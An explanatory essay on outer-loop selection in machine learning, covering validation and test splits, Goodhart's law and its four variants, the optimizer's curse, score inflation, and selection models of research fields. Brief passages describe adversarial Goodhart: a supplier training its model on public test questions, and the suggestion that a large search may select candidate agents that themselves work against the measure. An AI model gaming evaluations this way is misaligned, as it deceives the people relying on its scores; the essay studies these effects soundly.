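# Outer-loop selection in machine learning: Goodhart's law without anyone gaming the measure

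## Training, held-out data and Goodhart's law

In outer-loop selection, people or programs score trained models, or recipes for training them, and keep the highest-scoring ones. This outer loop surrounds the inner loop, the training process that changes a single model's internal numbers step by step. A researcher who trains ten image classifiers and publishes the most accurate one has run an outer loop. A program that drops the lower-scoring half of its training runs every hour is also running one. In a looser sense, so is a research field whose members abandon methods that fall behind on a shared test.

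An outer loop chooses among candidates. The goal is to find the candidate with the best true performance, meaning how well it would do on average on new data from the population of interest. But the choice relies on a proxy, a score on a limited set of examples, and picking the highest score tends to favor candidates whose scores overestimate their true performance. Economists and computer scientists discuss such failures as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Most discussions of the law involve somebody gaming a measure, but outer-loop selection can make scores differ from true performance even when nobody does.

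### How a model learns

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the right answers. Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the slope for one weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight falls by 0.02. In the common "stochastic" version, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and a run may take millions of steps. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the method back to Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, a machine that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes and corrected its weights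 after each mistake.

Training software usually saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The last checkpoint is not always the best, because a network that trains for too long can start to memorise its examples. Hyperparameters are the settings that gradient descent does not change, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *Model Selection*, a set of Princeton University course notes, describes them as "knobs" that govern how the model learns its lower-level parameters. People usually choose hyperparameters by trying several values and comparing the results.

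### Three sets of data and a rule for each

Training loss is a poor guide to performance on new data, so practitioners divide their data into three sets. The training set is used for gradient descent, and developers can use it almost however they like. The validation set, or development set, is used to choose among candidates, and the test set is used to measure the finished model. According to *Data Splitting*, a section of an online textbook, developers should use the test set only at the very end, because looking at it sooner makes it part of development.

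A training set and a test set would not be enough, and HSF Training's *Hyperparameters and validation* explains why. If a person repeatedly changes a hyperparameter, checks the loss on the test set, and keeps or reverts the change, the settings end up fitted to the test set. The person is acting as a minimisation algorithm, though a slow one with few dimensions to search. Using a separate validation set for these decisions keeps the test set out of the fitting.

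O'Reilly's *Using a hold-out test set* warns that once a developer has used the validation score to choose hyperparameters, it no longer estimates performance on new data well, because the developer ran many tests and kept the best result. DevPath's *Model Performance on the Test Set* makes the same point about early stopping, which ends a run when the validation score stops improving. Where data is scarce, developers often use cross-validation, which averages the score over several random divisions into training and validation data. The average is less noisy, but Fleuret's *Proper evaluation protocols* notes that no estimator of its variance is unbiased for every distribution, so a developer cannot be sure how much noise remains.

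Fleuret's lecture says that tuning on the test set "should be avoided at all costs". It also says that thousands of researchers have run millions of experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for hundreds of papers. Each researcher may have kept a separate validation set, but as a group they still went from code to test score to paper and back to code. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that statisticians prescribed keeping test sets in a locked vault, while machine learning practitioners put them on the internet.

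### From a training run to a published result

Suppose a team sets out to publish a better image classifier. Somebody compares scores and keeps a winner at each of these points:

1. The team tries several network designs on a small, cheap data set and takes the leader forward. Model builders long used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, in this way before they moved up to the much larger ImageNet.
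2. It trains the chosen design with thirty combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the combination with the highest validation accuracy. Some teams instead train a population of models side by side and, partway through, overwrite the laggards with copies of the leaders.
3. It repeats the winning recipe with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and keeps the best run.
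4. Within that run it keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation score.
5. It measures the checkpoint on the public test set. If the result beats the published record, the team writes a paper. If it does not, the team goes back to the designs or drops the project.
6. Other researchers compare the paper's number with earlier ones, and build on the method if it leads.

Gradient descent changed the weights throughout, but people or their scripts made all six choices. The choices of design, configuration, seed and checkpoint can all use validation data, as the textbooks allow, but the decision to publish and the competition between papers depend on test-set results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it outperforms the state of the art on a relevant benchmark, a shared data set with a fixed way of scoring. The Max Planck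 essay cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 evaluations, which excludes the unreported evaluations behind each paper.

Programs can run much of this sequence too. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system in which a language model edits training code, runs short experiments and keeps the edits that lower validation loss. Smith's own experiment, on finding recurring patterns in DNA, suggests that selection can account for much of such a system's performance. Smith built an agent that formed hypotheses, made predictions and reconciled them with results, then compared ten stripped-down or altered versions of it with a baseline that drew one-shot answers from the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the baseline. On a held-out genomic benchmark, the best result from the agent loops and the best one-shot answer scored within 0.002 of each other. This is one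 preprint on one problem, so it is weak evidence about research agents in general, but here drawing many candidates and keeping the top scorer did about as well as the more elaborate procedure.

### What Goodhart said

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...", which he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line". Most people now know this law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's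 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's explanation is that a new control mechanism gives people a reason to act differently, and that the authorities like to show they have met their targets. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales predict births, but if a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry and have children without rings. Steele says the law concerns regularities that were real under the old arrangements, and that spurious regularities are an important but separate danger.

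On that reading, Goodhart did not have lucky validation scores in mind, but similar luck may have played a part in the case he described. The banks chose measures because their past records looked steadiest, and the steadiest of several records probably looks that way partly by chance. Such a measure would tend to become less steady afterwards even if no bank or borrower changed its behaviour. Goodhart does not make this argument, and the oil shock and inflation of those years make it hard to say how much of the later instability chance would explain.

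### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) deliberately widened the term in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and acknowledged that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. In their basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps the states of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. They distinguish four ways the link between M and G can fail.

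Regressional Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. If the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, states with a high M tend to have both a high G and a high error, so G will be predictably lower than M among states selected for high M. For example, if twenty training runs differ only in their seed, the run with the highest validation accuracy probably had some luck with borderline images. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

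In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, a team might rank designs by their accuracy after one hour of training, which tracks final accuracy among ordinary designs. A long search might then find designs that learn fast for an hour and stall.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a team might notice that its better language models write longer answers, impose a minimum length on every model, and get longer answers of the same quality.

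Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, a supplier might train its model on the questions in a public test because it knows a customer will use that test to compare models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that people who invoke the law most often mean this mechanism. They also suggest a rough order in which the mechanisms appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If that is right, a modest search over seeds and learning rates will run into regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise in the measure, well before the other three.

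Selection on a proxy can still be useful despite these problems. In the simple noise model, the states that pass the threshold have a higher expected G than the rest, though lower than their M scores suggest. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a formal result in which the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. As large errors become more common relative to large values of the goal, further optimisation goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful, at which point tighter selection lowers the expected value of the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, also notes that a proxy need not become harmful under optimisation pressure.

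### Goodhart without an agent

The four mechanisms sort failures by cause. For outer loops, it matters more whether the proxy would still diverge from the goal if every participant were honest and unaware of the measure's flaws. If it would, the failure is a case of agentless Goodhart.

The twenty seeds pass easily. So does the cartoon example in Hardt's *The reusable holdout* (2015), in which researchers test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne to find one with a p-value below the usual significance threshold. The designs that learn fast and stall also pass, as does the team that lengthened its models' answers, because it made an honest mistake about cause and effect. Steele's couples pass too, because they change their behaviour only in order to get married.

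The supplier who trains on the test questions is gaming the measure. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) also involves gaming, since the training data are clean but future agents manipulate, at a known cost, the inputs that a predictive model relies on. Goodhart's own work on machine learning is therefore about the case where someone games the measure.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some candidates that themselves carry out adversarial strategies. Such a candidate counts as a participant working against the measure, so the case fails the test even if everybody who runs the search is honest. A search over the seeds and learning rates of an image classifier hardly raises this issue, but a search over capable agents might.

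### Score inflation and regret

Selection on a noisy score can cause score inflation and regret. Score inflation is the amount by which the winner's score on the selection data exceeds its true performance. Regret is the amount by which the best available candidate's true performance exceeds the winner's. The following example uses three invented models, scored on two alternative validation sets, to show how much inflation and regret can differ. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

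| Model | True performance | Score on set X | Score on set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 90 | 78 |
| B | 79 | 85 | 79 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 74 |

On set X the chooser picks A, with a score of 90. Regret is zero because A is the best of the three models, but inflation is six points, so a hospital that requires 88 per cent before it will use a model would wrongly accept A. On set Y the chooser picks B, with a score of 79. Inflation is zero because the published figure is right, but the users get a model five points worse than one the team already had.

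Benchmark rankings seem to be more reliable than benchmark scores. According to the Max Planck essay, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but accuracies do not carry over even between similar data sets. This pattern would be expected if inflation were common and regret small, but it is weak evidence for inflation because one set of pictures may be harder than another.

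Correcting for inflation also may not reduce regret. Subtracting six points from every score on set X would give A its true score but wouldn't change the choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a better estimate, which allows for noise by pulling extreme scores towards typical values, removes the predictable disappointment but still uses only the information in the score. They also give an example where such an estimate does improve the choice. Suppose true values vary around zero with a variance of 1, and each score is the true value plus or minus 10, with even odds. The scores then fall into two clumps. A chooser who takes the highest score always picks from the upper clump, and so misses the best candidate about half the time. A chooser who knows how the noise works can subtract 10 from the scores in the upper clump, add 10 to those in the lower one, and compare all the candidates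 at almost their true values.

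## Which of these processes are selection, and whether gradient descent is

Picking a checkpoint, searching over hyperparameters and abandoning methods that trail on a benchmark seem quite different. Grouping them together and separating them from gradient descent, the inner loop, makes sense only if they are all selection in a sense that gradient descent is not. Biologists and philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions for selection, mostly with organisms in mind, while optimisation researchers use a looser definition. Gradient descent is selection under some of these definitions but not others.

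### Conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. A population evolves while all three hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation and describes the core of such summaries as variation, heredity and fitness differences.

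Lewontin's principles do not require genes or competition for anything scarce. Offspring could resemble their parents because of culture. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that is natural selection. Natural selection can also act on molecules. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. When the mixture contained an inhibitor, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. But he does require reproduction. He reports a view of life's origin in which the first complex molecules did not copy themselves, so natural selection could not act on them.

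The psychologist Donald Campbell had a more general scheme, blind variation and selective retention. Some process produces variants with no information about which will work, a test favours some of them, and something preserves or copies the ones that pass. An evenly spaced grid of learning rates is blind, though not random, if the person who draws it up does not know which value will work best. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, name Campbell among the philosophers of science who discussed how theories evolve in this way. Campbell also formulated a law much like Goodhart's, about the corruption of social indicators.

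Philosophers use "natural selection" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls "capacious" and "focused". The capacious sense covers Darwin's whole cycle, including inheritance. The focused sense covers only the step in which some variants do better than others because of their traits. The conditions for the full cycle remain in dispute, and one recent reformulation does not require reproduction. The focused sense is more useful for outer loops because keeping the best of twenty seeds fits it, even though no seed has offspring.

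### A selection term and a transmission term

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, makes the focused sense exact:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a trait of each member of a population, w is the number of copies or offspring the member leaves, and Δz is the average difference in z between the member and those copies. A bar marks a population average. The first term measures selection, and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures transmission, which is any change in the trait between a member and its copies.

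For example, suppose four models have true accuracies of 70, 72, 74 and 76 per cent, with a mean of 73. A program replaces the worst with a copy of the best, so the values of w are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the selection term is 1.5 points. The program then changes one of the copy's hyperparameters, and its accuracy falls to 74. This makes the transmission term −0.5, and the mean rises by one point. If the copy had fallen to 70, the two terms would have cancelled and the mean would have stayed at 73. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha would still call that natural selection, because selection acted and biased transmission offset it.

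In practice the program can select only on validation scores. If a lucky score leads it to keep the 70 per cent model and delete the 72 per cent one, the selection term for true accuracy drops from 1.5 points to 1. Noise in the proxy weakens selection for the goal without weakening selection for the proxy.

When one model trains alone, the population has one member, so w cannot vary. The equation's selection term is therefore zero, and all the improvement from gradient descent falls under transmission. The same is true of fifty models training side by side, as long as nobody stops or copies any of them.

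### The outer loops against the conditions

| Process | Variation | Differential success | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a checkpoint | Yes, within one run | Yes, once | Not as a result of the choice |
| Random search over hyperparameters | Yes | Yes, once | No |
| Population-based training | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Yes |
| A research field | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, loosely |
| Gradient descent on one model | No rivals | No | Each step starts from the last |

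Each checkpoint in a training run descends from the one before and is usually much like it. The validation scores don't affect which checkpoints the run produces. The team uses them only afterwards, to choose a checkpoint from a single lineage. If the team then resumes training from the best checkpoint, the score does affect what comes next, and the procedure starts to look more like breeding.

In random search, a program draws each configuration independently, so a good draw leaves no descendants and the fortieth draw is on average no better than the first. In some other searches, the program tries new settings close to those that worked before, which adds a kind of heredity. Population-based training, where a program overwrites weak models with altered copies of strong ones, clearly meets all three conditions.

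Researchers copy the methods that lead a benchmark, modify them and teach them to students. This inheritance is messy, because a new method may borrow from a dozen old ones, but Lewontin requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he explicitly allows inheritance to be cultural.

Score inflation does not require heredity. None of the twenty seeds had offspring, yet the winner's score was still partly luck. Heredity matters because it makes later candidates depend on earlier scores, so a quirk of the validation set that helped one winner can keep helping its descendants.

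### Selection and control

Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, draws the boundary differently in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process, as Demski defines it, can try any option and get direct feedback on it, trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile in flight, gets only one path, and each adjustment affects both the result and the adjustments still open to it.

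Gradient descent is selection on this definition, because it doesn't matter if a network performs badly during training as long as the finished one works. Demski puts stochastic gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side, even though its feedback is imperfect. He doesn't think it matters that a local search considers only small changes to its current option, since the other options remain available. He is less sure how to define the boundary. One of his candidate definitions is that only the end result matters in selection, but he notes that evolution seems not to fit this definition despite being an obvious case of selection.

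In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim places gradient descent somewhere between the two because it navigates through the space of options, but he still calls it selection in almost all applications. He rejects, however, a popular simplification in which an optimiser samples n points and keeps the one with the highest value. Sampling more points means more optimisation in that model, whereas a long search by gradient descent may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. Manheim thinks extreme values of the proxy, or of the inputs, are better warning signs.

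Both concern whether the options an optimiser tries have consequences of their own. That question is reasonable for a system that acts in the world, but it leaves open whether an option can be chosen because its score was lucky. Gradient descent doesn't choose between scored options. The software calculates a slope at the current weights and uses it to adjust them. The slope does rank every tiny change at once, but the ranking comes from one calculation, not from separate scores that could each be lucky.

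Gradient descent is still subject to Goodhart's law. A network that memorises its examples has a low training loss and mediocre true performance, even though nobody has gamed the measure. In an outer loop, the size of the gap between measured and true performance depends on how many candidates the chooser compares, how noisy their scores are and how similar the candidates are. In the inner loop, it depends more on the number of weights, the amount of data and the length of training.

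### Random mutation that behaves like gradient descent

The best case for calling gradient descent selection comes from a procedure that plainly is selection and yet follows almost the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple form of neuroevolution, which trains a network by random mutation:

1. Compute the loss U of the current network.
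2. Add a small random number to every weight, using a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Keep the mutant if its loss is no higher. If its loss is higher by ΔU, keep it with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the parent.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the test is. Nobody computes a slope at any point. But when the mutations are small, the weights move on average by

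−(βσ²/2) ∇U

per step, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. This happens because mutations point uphill as often as downhill. The test keeps all the downhill ones and throws out some of the uphill ones, more of them where the slope is steep, so the survivors lean downhill in proportion to the slope. With σ at 0.01, β at 10 and a slope of 2, the average move is about 0.001, while a typical mutation is ten times larger. If β is infinite, so that a mutant survives only when its loss has not risen, the average move still points down the slope but its length no longer depends on the steepness.

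Whitelam and colleagues checked this on small networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. With infinite β and a network of 90 weights and biases, individual mutation runs wandered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely except for some of the largest weights. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of the mutation runs was essentially the network gradient descent produced. In a test with finite β, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average resembled it.

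Selection can imitate gradient descent without a population, using only a parent and one mutant at a time. One could fairly describe gradient descent as a shortcut through a huge number of tiny selection events. Where the correspondence holds, Whitelam and colleagues also expect networks from the two methods to perform equally well on new data, which suggests that knowing a process is selection is not enough to predict how badly it overfits.

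The result has limited bearing on outer loops, though. It requires small mutations, and a new seed or a doubled learning rate is usually a large jump. It does not extend to populations of networks that exchange information, or to mutations of a network's design. The match also appears in the average over many runs, which cancels most of the luck in individual runs, whereas an outer loop that keeps the best of 1,000 runs favors the lucky ones.

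The same analysis supports a view of training as sampling. With finite β and a long enough run, the probability of finding the network at weights x becomes proportional to e^(−βU(x)). At a β of 1,000, a set of weights whose loss is lower by 0.001 is about 2.7 times as likely. Many sets of weights can compute the same function, so this process also samples functions, favouring those that many low-loss settings produce. A network sampled this way resembles one that was selected by filtering a very large pool.

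But that distribution describes where the mutation procedure ends up after a very long time. With infinite β, the procedure may never reach the lowest loss. Gradient descent without noise does not sample from this distribution, because it moves downhill from its starting point. A single draw, however it is produced, involves no choice between draws. The outer loop begins when somebody makes twenty draws and keeps the one with the best validation score.

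### Poor methods among honest labs

A research field is the outer loop with the most people in it, but Smaldino and McElreath built a model to show how a field's methods could deteriorate even if every researcher were honest. They apply Darwin's conditions for selection to laboratories. Research practices vary, some lead to more publications and therefore better jobs, and students pick up their teachers' practices.

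The model has 100 labs, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. The false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and the chance that a lab starts an investigation in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Journals always accept positive results on new hypotheses and never accept negative ones. After each time step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs dies. The lab with the most accumulated credit in another random ten founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small mutations.

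All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, and so wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false hypotheses. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort mutate, effort fell and false discoveries rose. By the model's formulas, if nobody replicates anything, a lab at the starting values publishes about 0.08 results per time step, and 36 per cent of them are false. A lab with the minimum effort publishes about 0.68, and 88 per cent are false. Effort falls because low-effort labs publish more and so leave more successors, even though no lab in the model cheats or responds to an incentive.

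Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed one lowered the original lab's payoff by 100 times what the finding had added. Some careless labs always escaped detection, and the most productive labs were among them. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description. They found a coding error that had kept each lab's replication rate from affecting its success, but correcting it did not change the main conclusion. In the corrected version, labs that could change their replication rate briefly replicated almost everything, with less and less care, before they returned to careless new work.

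A simulation can only show that the argument is consistent. For evidence that something like this happens, Smaldino and McElreath looked at 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement over six decades, despite repeated calls for it. That fits their account, but it would also fit researchers knowingly cutting corners, and they think the truth is probably a mixture. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) restates the minimum requirement as bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, where success correlates with metrics that people could exploit.

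Neither model includes benchmarks, but both are easy to extend to machine learning. A lab that compares methods on one seed instead of ten finishes sooner and reports more gains that are due to luck. If those gains lead to publications and jobs, the one-seed habit could spread among people who sincerely believe one seed is enough.

### Wanting a high score

An obvious objection to calling any of this agentless is that people run these loops, or write the scripts that do, and they want high scores. A researcher who tries thirty configurations and keeps the best, for example, cares about the score.

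But wanting a high score is different from intending to exploit errors in the measure. Most researchers want a high validation score because they take it as evidence of a good model. If they knew exactly how much of each candidate's score was luck, they would subtract it and choose again, whereas a researcher gaming the measure would keep the lucky candidate because their goal was a high published score.

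The inflation also stays the same if no person is involved. A script that returns the highest of thirty numbers has no motive, but given the same thirty candidates, its winner has the same inflated score. Human ambition can still make the inflation worse without changing the mechanism, because somebody who badly wants a record will try 300 configurations instead of thirty, and a larger pool has more chances of a lucky score.

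Motives are often mixed. A researcher may half know that reporting the best seed makes a method look better than it is, and do it because everyone else does. Outsiders usually can't distinguish this from an honest mistake, and the researcher may not be able to either. But a gap counts as agentless if it would have arisen even if everyone had been honest, so a field can have both such a gap and some deliberate gaming.

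## Why the best-scoring candidate looks better than it is

If the errors in a set of validation scores are well behaved, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how inflated the winner's score tends to be and to show that the winner is usually still the right choice. Searching harder can make the result worse only under conditions that this simple case leaves out.

### The highest of several noisy scores

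Each candidate's score has two parts:

measured score = true performance + error

The error averages zero over all the validation sets the team might have drawn, so the score of a candidate chosen in advance is right on average. Now suppose that K candidates are equally good, and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation e. The winner is then simply the candidate with the largest error. That error could be negative only if all K errors were, and with 16 candidates the chance of this is 1 in 65,536. The expected score inflation is

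inflation = e × m(K)

where m(K) is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. Inflation therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates. It also shrinks slowly with more data, because halving e takes four times as many validation examples.

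Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several investments and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen investment is worth less than its estimate on average. With three options of equal value and estimation errors of standard deviation 1, the expected shortfall is 0.85.

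The expected disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because that option can get the highest estimate without luck. Smith and Winkler's first figures for this case came from a faulty simulation, and their 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. At that distance, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, it has the highest estimate 98 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is only 0.07.

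### Sixteen models and a thousand questions

Suppose a team trains 16 models, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and tests each on its own random set of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of the 16 scores will be, on average, about 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 2.2 points. If the team picks the model with that score, it will typically report an accuracy of about 82.2 per cent for a model no better than the other fifteen.

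Most teams give every model the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help any one model win. Only the part of the error that differs between models causes inflation. When the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, that part has a standard deviation of e√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation falls from 1.26 points to 0.63, and the expected inflation falls from 2.2 points to about 1.1. For real models, ρ depends on how often they miss the same questions.

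### How much of the lead is real

If all the models are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the team picks. Suppose instead that their true accuracies vary around 80 per cent with a standard deviation s of 1 point, and that the errors are independent again. The variance of the scores is s² + e², here 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, so their standard deviation is 1.61 points. On average the winner scores 1.77 × 1.61 = 2.85 points above the mean of the pool. The share of this lead that is real is

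s² / (s² + e²)

or 1/2.6, about 38 per cent. The winner is truly about 1.1 points better than average, and the other 1.75 points are inflation. The team sees 82.85 per cent and gets a model that is right 81.1 per cent of the time.

Animal and plant breeders have long used the same calculation. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts the gain in the next generation (R) from the lead of the chosen parents (S) and the heritability (h²), the share of the variation that comes from genes parents can reliably pass on. If a farmer breeds from rams and ewes that all weigh 10 kilograms more than the flock's average for their sex, and the heritability is 0.3, their lambs should grow up about 3 kilograms heavier than average. The rest of the parents' lead came from things like good feed and luck. Testing a trained model on fresh data is like weighing the grown lambs, because only the true part of the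 model's lead shows up again.

In this example the top scorer is still the best pick. Each extra point of score adds 0.38 points to a model's expected true accuracy, so no other model in the pool has a higher expected value. The team may still miss the best one. On average the truly best of 16 models is 1.77 points above the mean, so the expected regret is about 0.7 points, but a random pick would have cost 1.77. A longer search increases the real lead and the inflation together:

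| Models compared | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 2.85 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 1.56 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.23 | 2.01 | 3.22 |

When the models' errors are correlated, selection tends to pick a better model and the winner's score is less inflated. At a correlation of 0.75, the part of the error that differs between models has a variance of only 0.4, and 71 per cent of the winner's lead is real. With 16 models, the real lead rises to about 1.5 points and the inflation falls to 0.6.

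### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian method called shrinkage. The team estimates how much the true values vary and how noisy the scores are, then pulls each score towards the average of the pool. In the example, the team would keep 38 per cent of each model's difference from that average, so the winner's score would fall from 82.85 to 81.1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar analysis that its author published a year after Smith and Winkler, also using hierarchical Bayesian methods.

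An unbiased score can still need correcting. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation, which depends on whether the model or the score is held fixed. For a given model, the average score over many possible tests is the true value. But the team has a given score and wants to know how good the models with that score tend to be. Among models that score 83, more have been lucky than unlucky, because more models have true values near 80 than near 86.

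Another commenter on the post worried that the adjusted estimates might only mask old mistakes. One did not see how to choose the prior, meaning the assumed spread of true values. A team can estimate that spread by taking the variance of its scores, 2.6 in the example, and subtracting the 1.6 that comes from sampling. With 16 models, the estimate is rough and can even be negative. Testing the winner alone on new questions is simpler.

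### Unequal errors

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every score is equally noisy, but it can reverse the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on the same forum post gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has an estimate written on it. The estimate on the first box is 50, and it is exact. Each of the other nine estimates has an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest estimate gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

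In a mixed pool like this, tighter selection can lower the true performance of the selected models even if every error follows a bell curve. Suppose the true accuracies again vary around 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team tests half its models on 10,000 questions and the other half on 200, and ranks them all together. Models that score 82 have an average true accuracy of 80.8 per cent. Models that score 84 average only about 80.5, because almost all of them took the short test. The team could solve the problem by shrinking each score toward the pool average, with more shrinkage for the short test, provided it still knew which test each model took.

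*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) examines a related effect in people's careers. According to *A normative theory of luck*, exceptional success in Denrell and Liu's model tends to occur where early luck makes later success more likely, so the most successful people can be less able than those just below them.

### Errors with heavy tails

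Very large errors can spoil a search even if they are rare. Suppose one evaluation in 10,000 wrongly records a score of 100 per cent, regardless of the model's performance. A search over 16 models will almost never encounter this bug. A search over 50,000 models will encounter it more than 99 per cent of the time and select a model whose score it affected. That model is on average no better than one chosen at random, so the longer search usually yields none of the improvement that the shorter one does.

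El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out general conditions for when this happens. In their main model, the measure M equals the goal G plus an independent error. If they keep only the candidates with the highest M, how G changes as the cut-off rises depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

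A strong candidate with G = 1 needs an error above 1 to pass a cut-off of 2, while a weak one with G = 0 needs an error above 2. If the errors are standard normal, the strong candidate is 7 times as likely to pass. At a cut-off of 4 it is about 43 times as likely, so raising the cut-off increases its advantage. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the ratio is constant beyond a certain cut-off, and raising the cut-off further achieves nothing. If they follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the advantage shrinks. When the chance of an error larger than x falls as x^(−2.5), the strong candidate is 5.7 times as likely to pass at a cut-off of 2, but only 1.27 times as likely at 11 and 1.03 times at 101. The candidates that pass a very high cut-off are then nearly a random sample of the pool.

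All but one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems assume that the error has nothing to do with the goal. The exception is a worst case in which worse candidates have errors with heavier tails. The expected goal then falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption altogether and analysed two cases, which give the first and last rows here:

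| Goal | Error | The goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, and smaller in spread than the goal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the pool's average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Eventually falls |
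| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, and larger for worse candidates | Falls towards its minimum |

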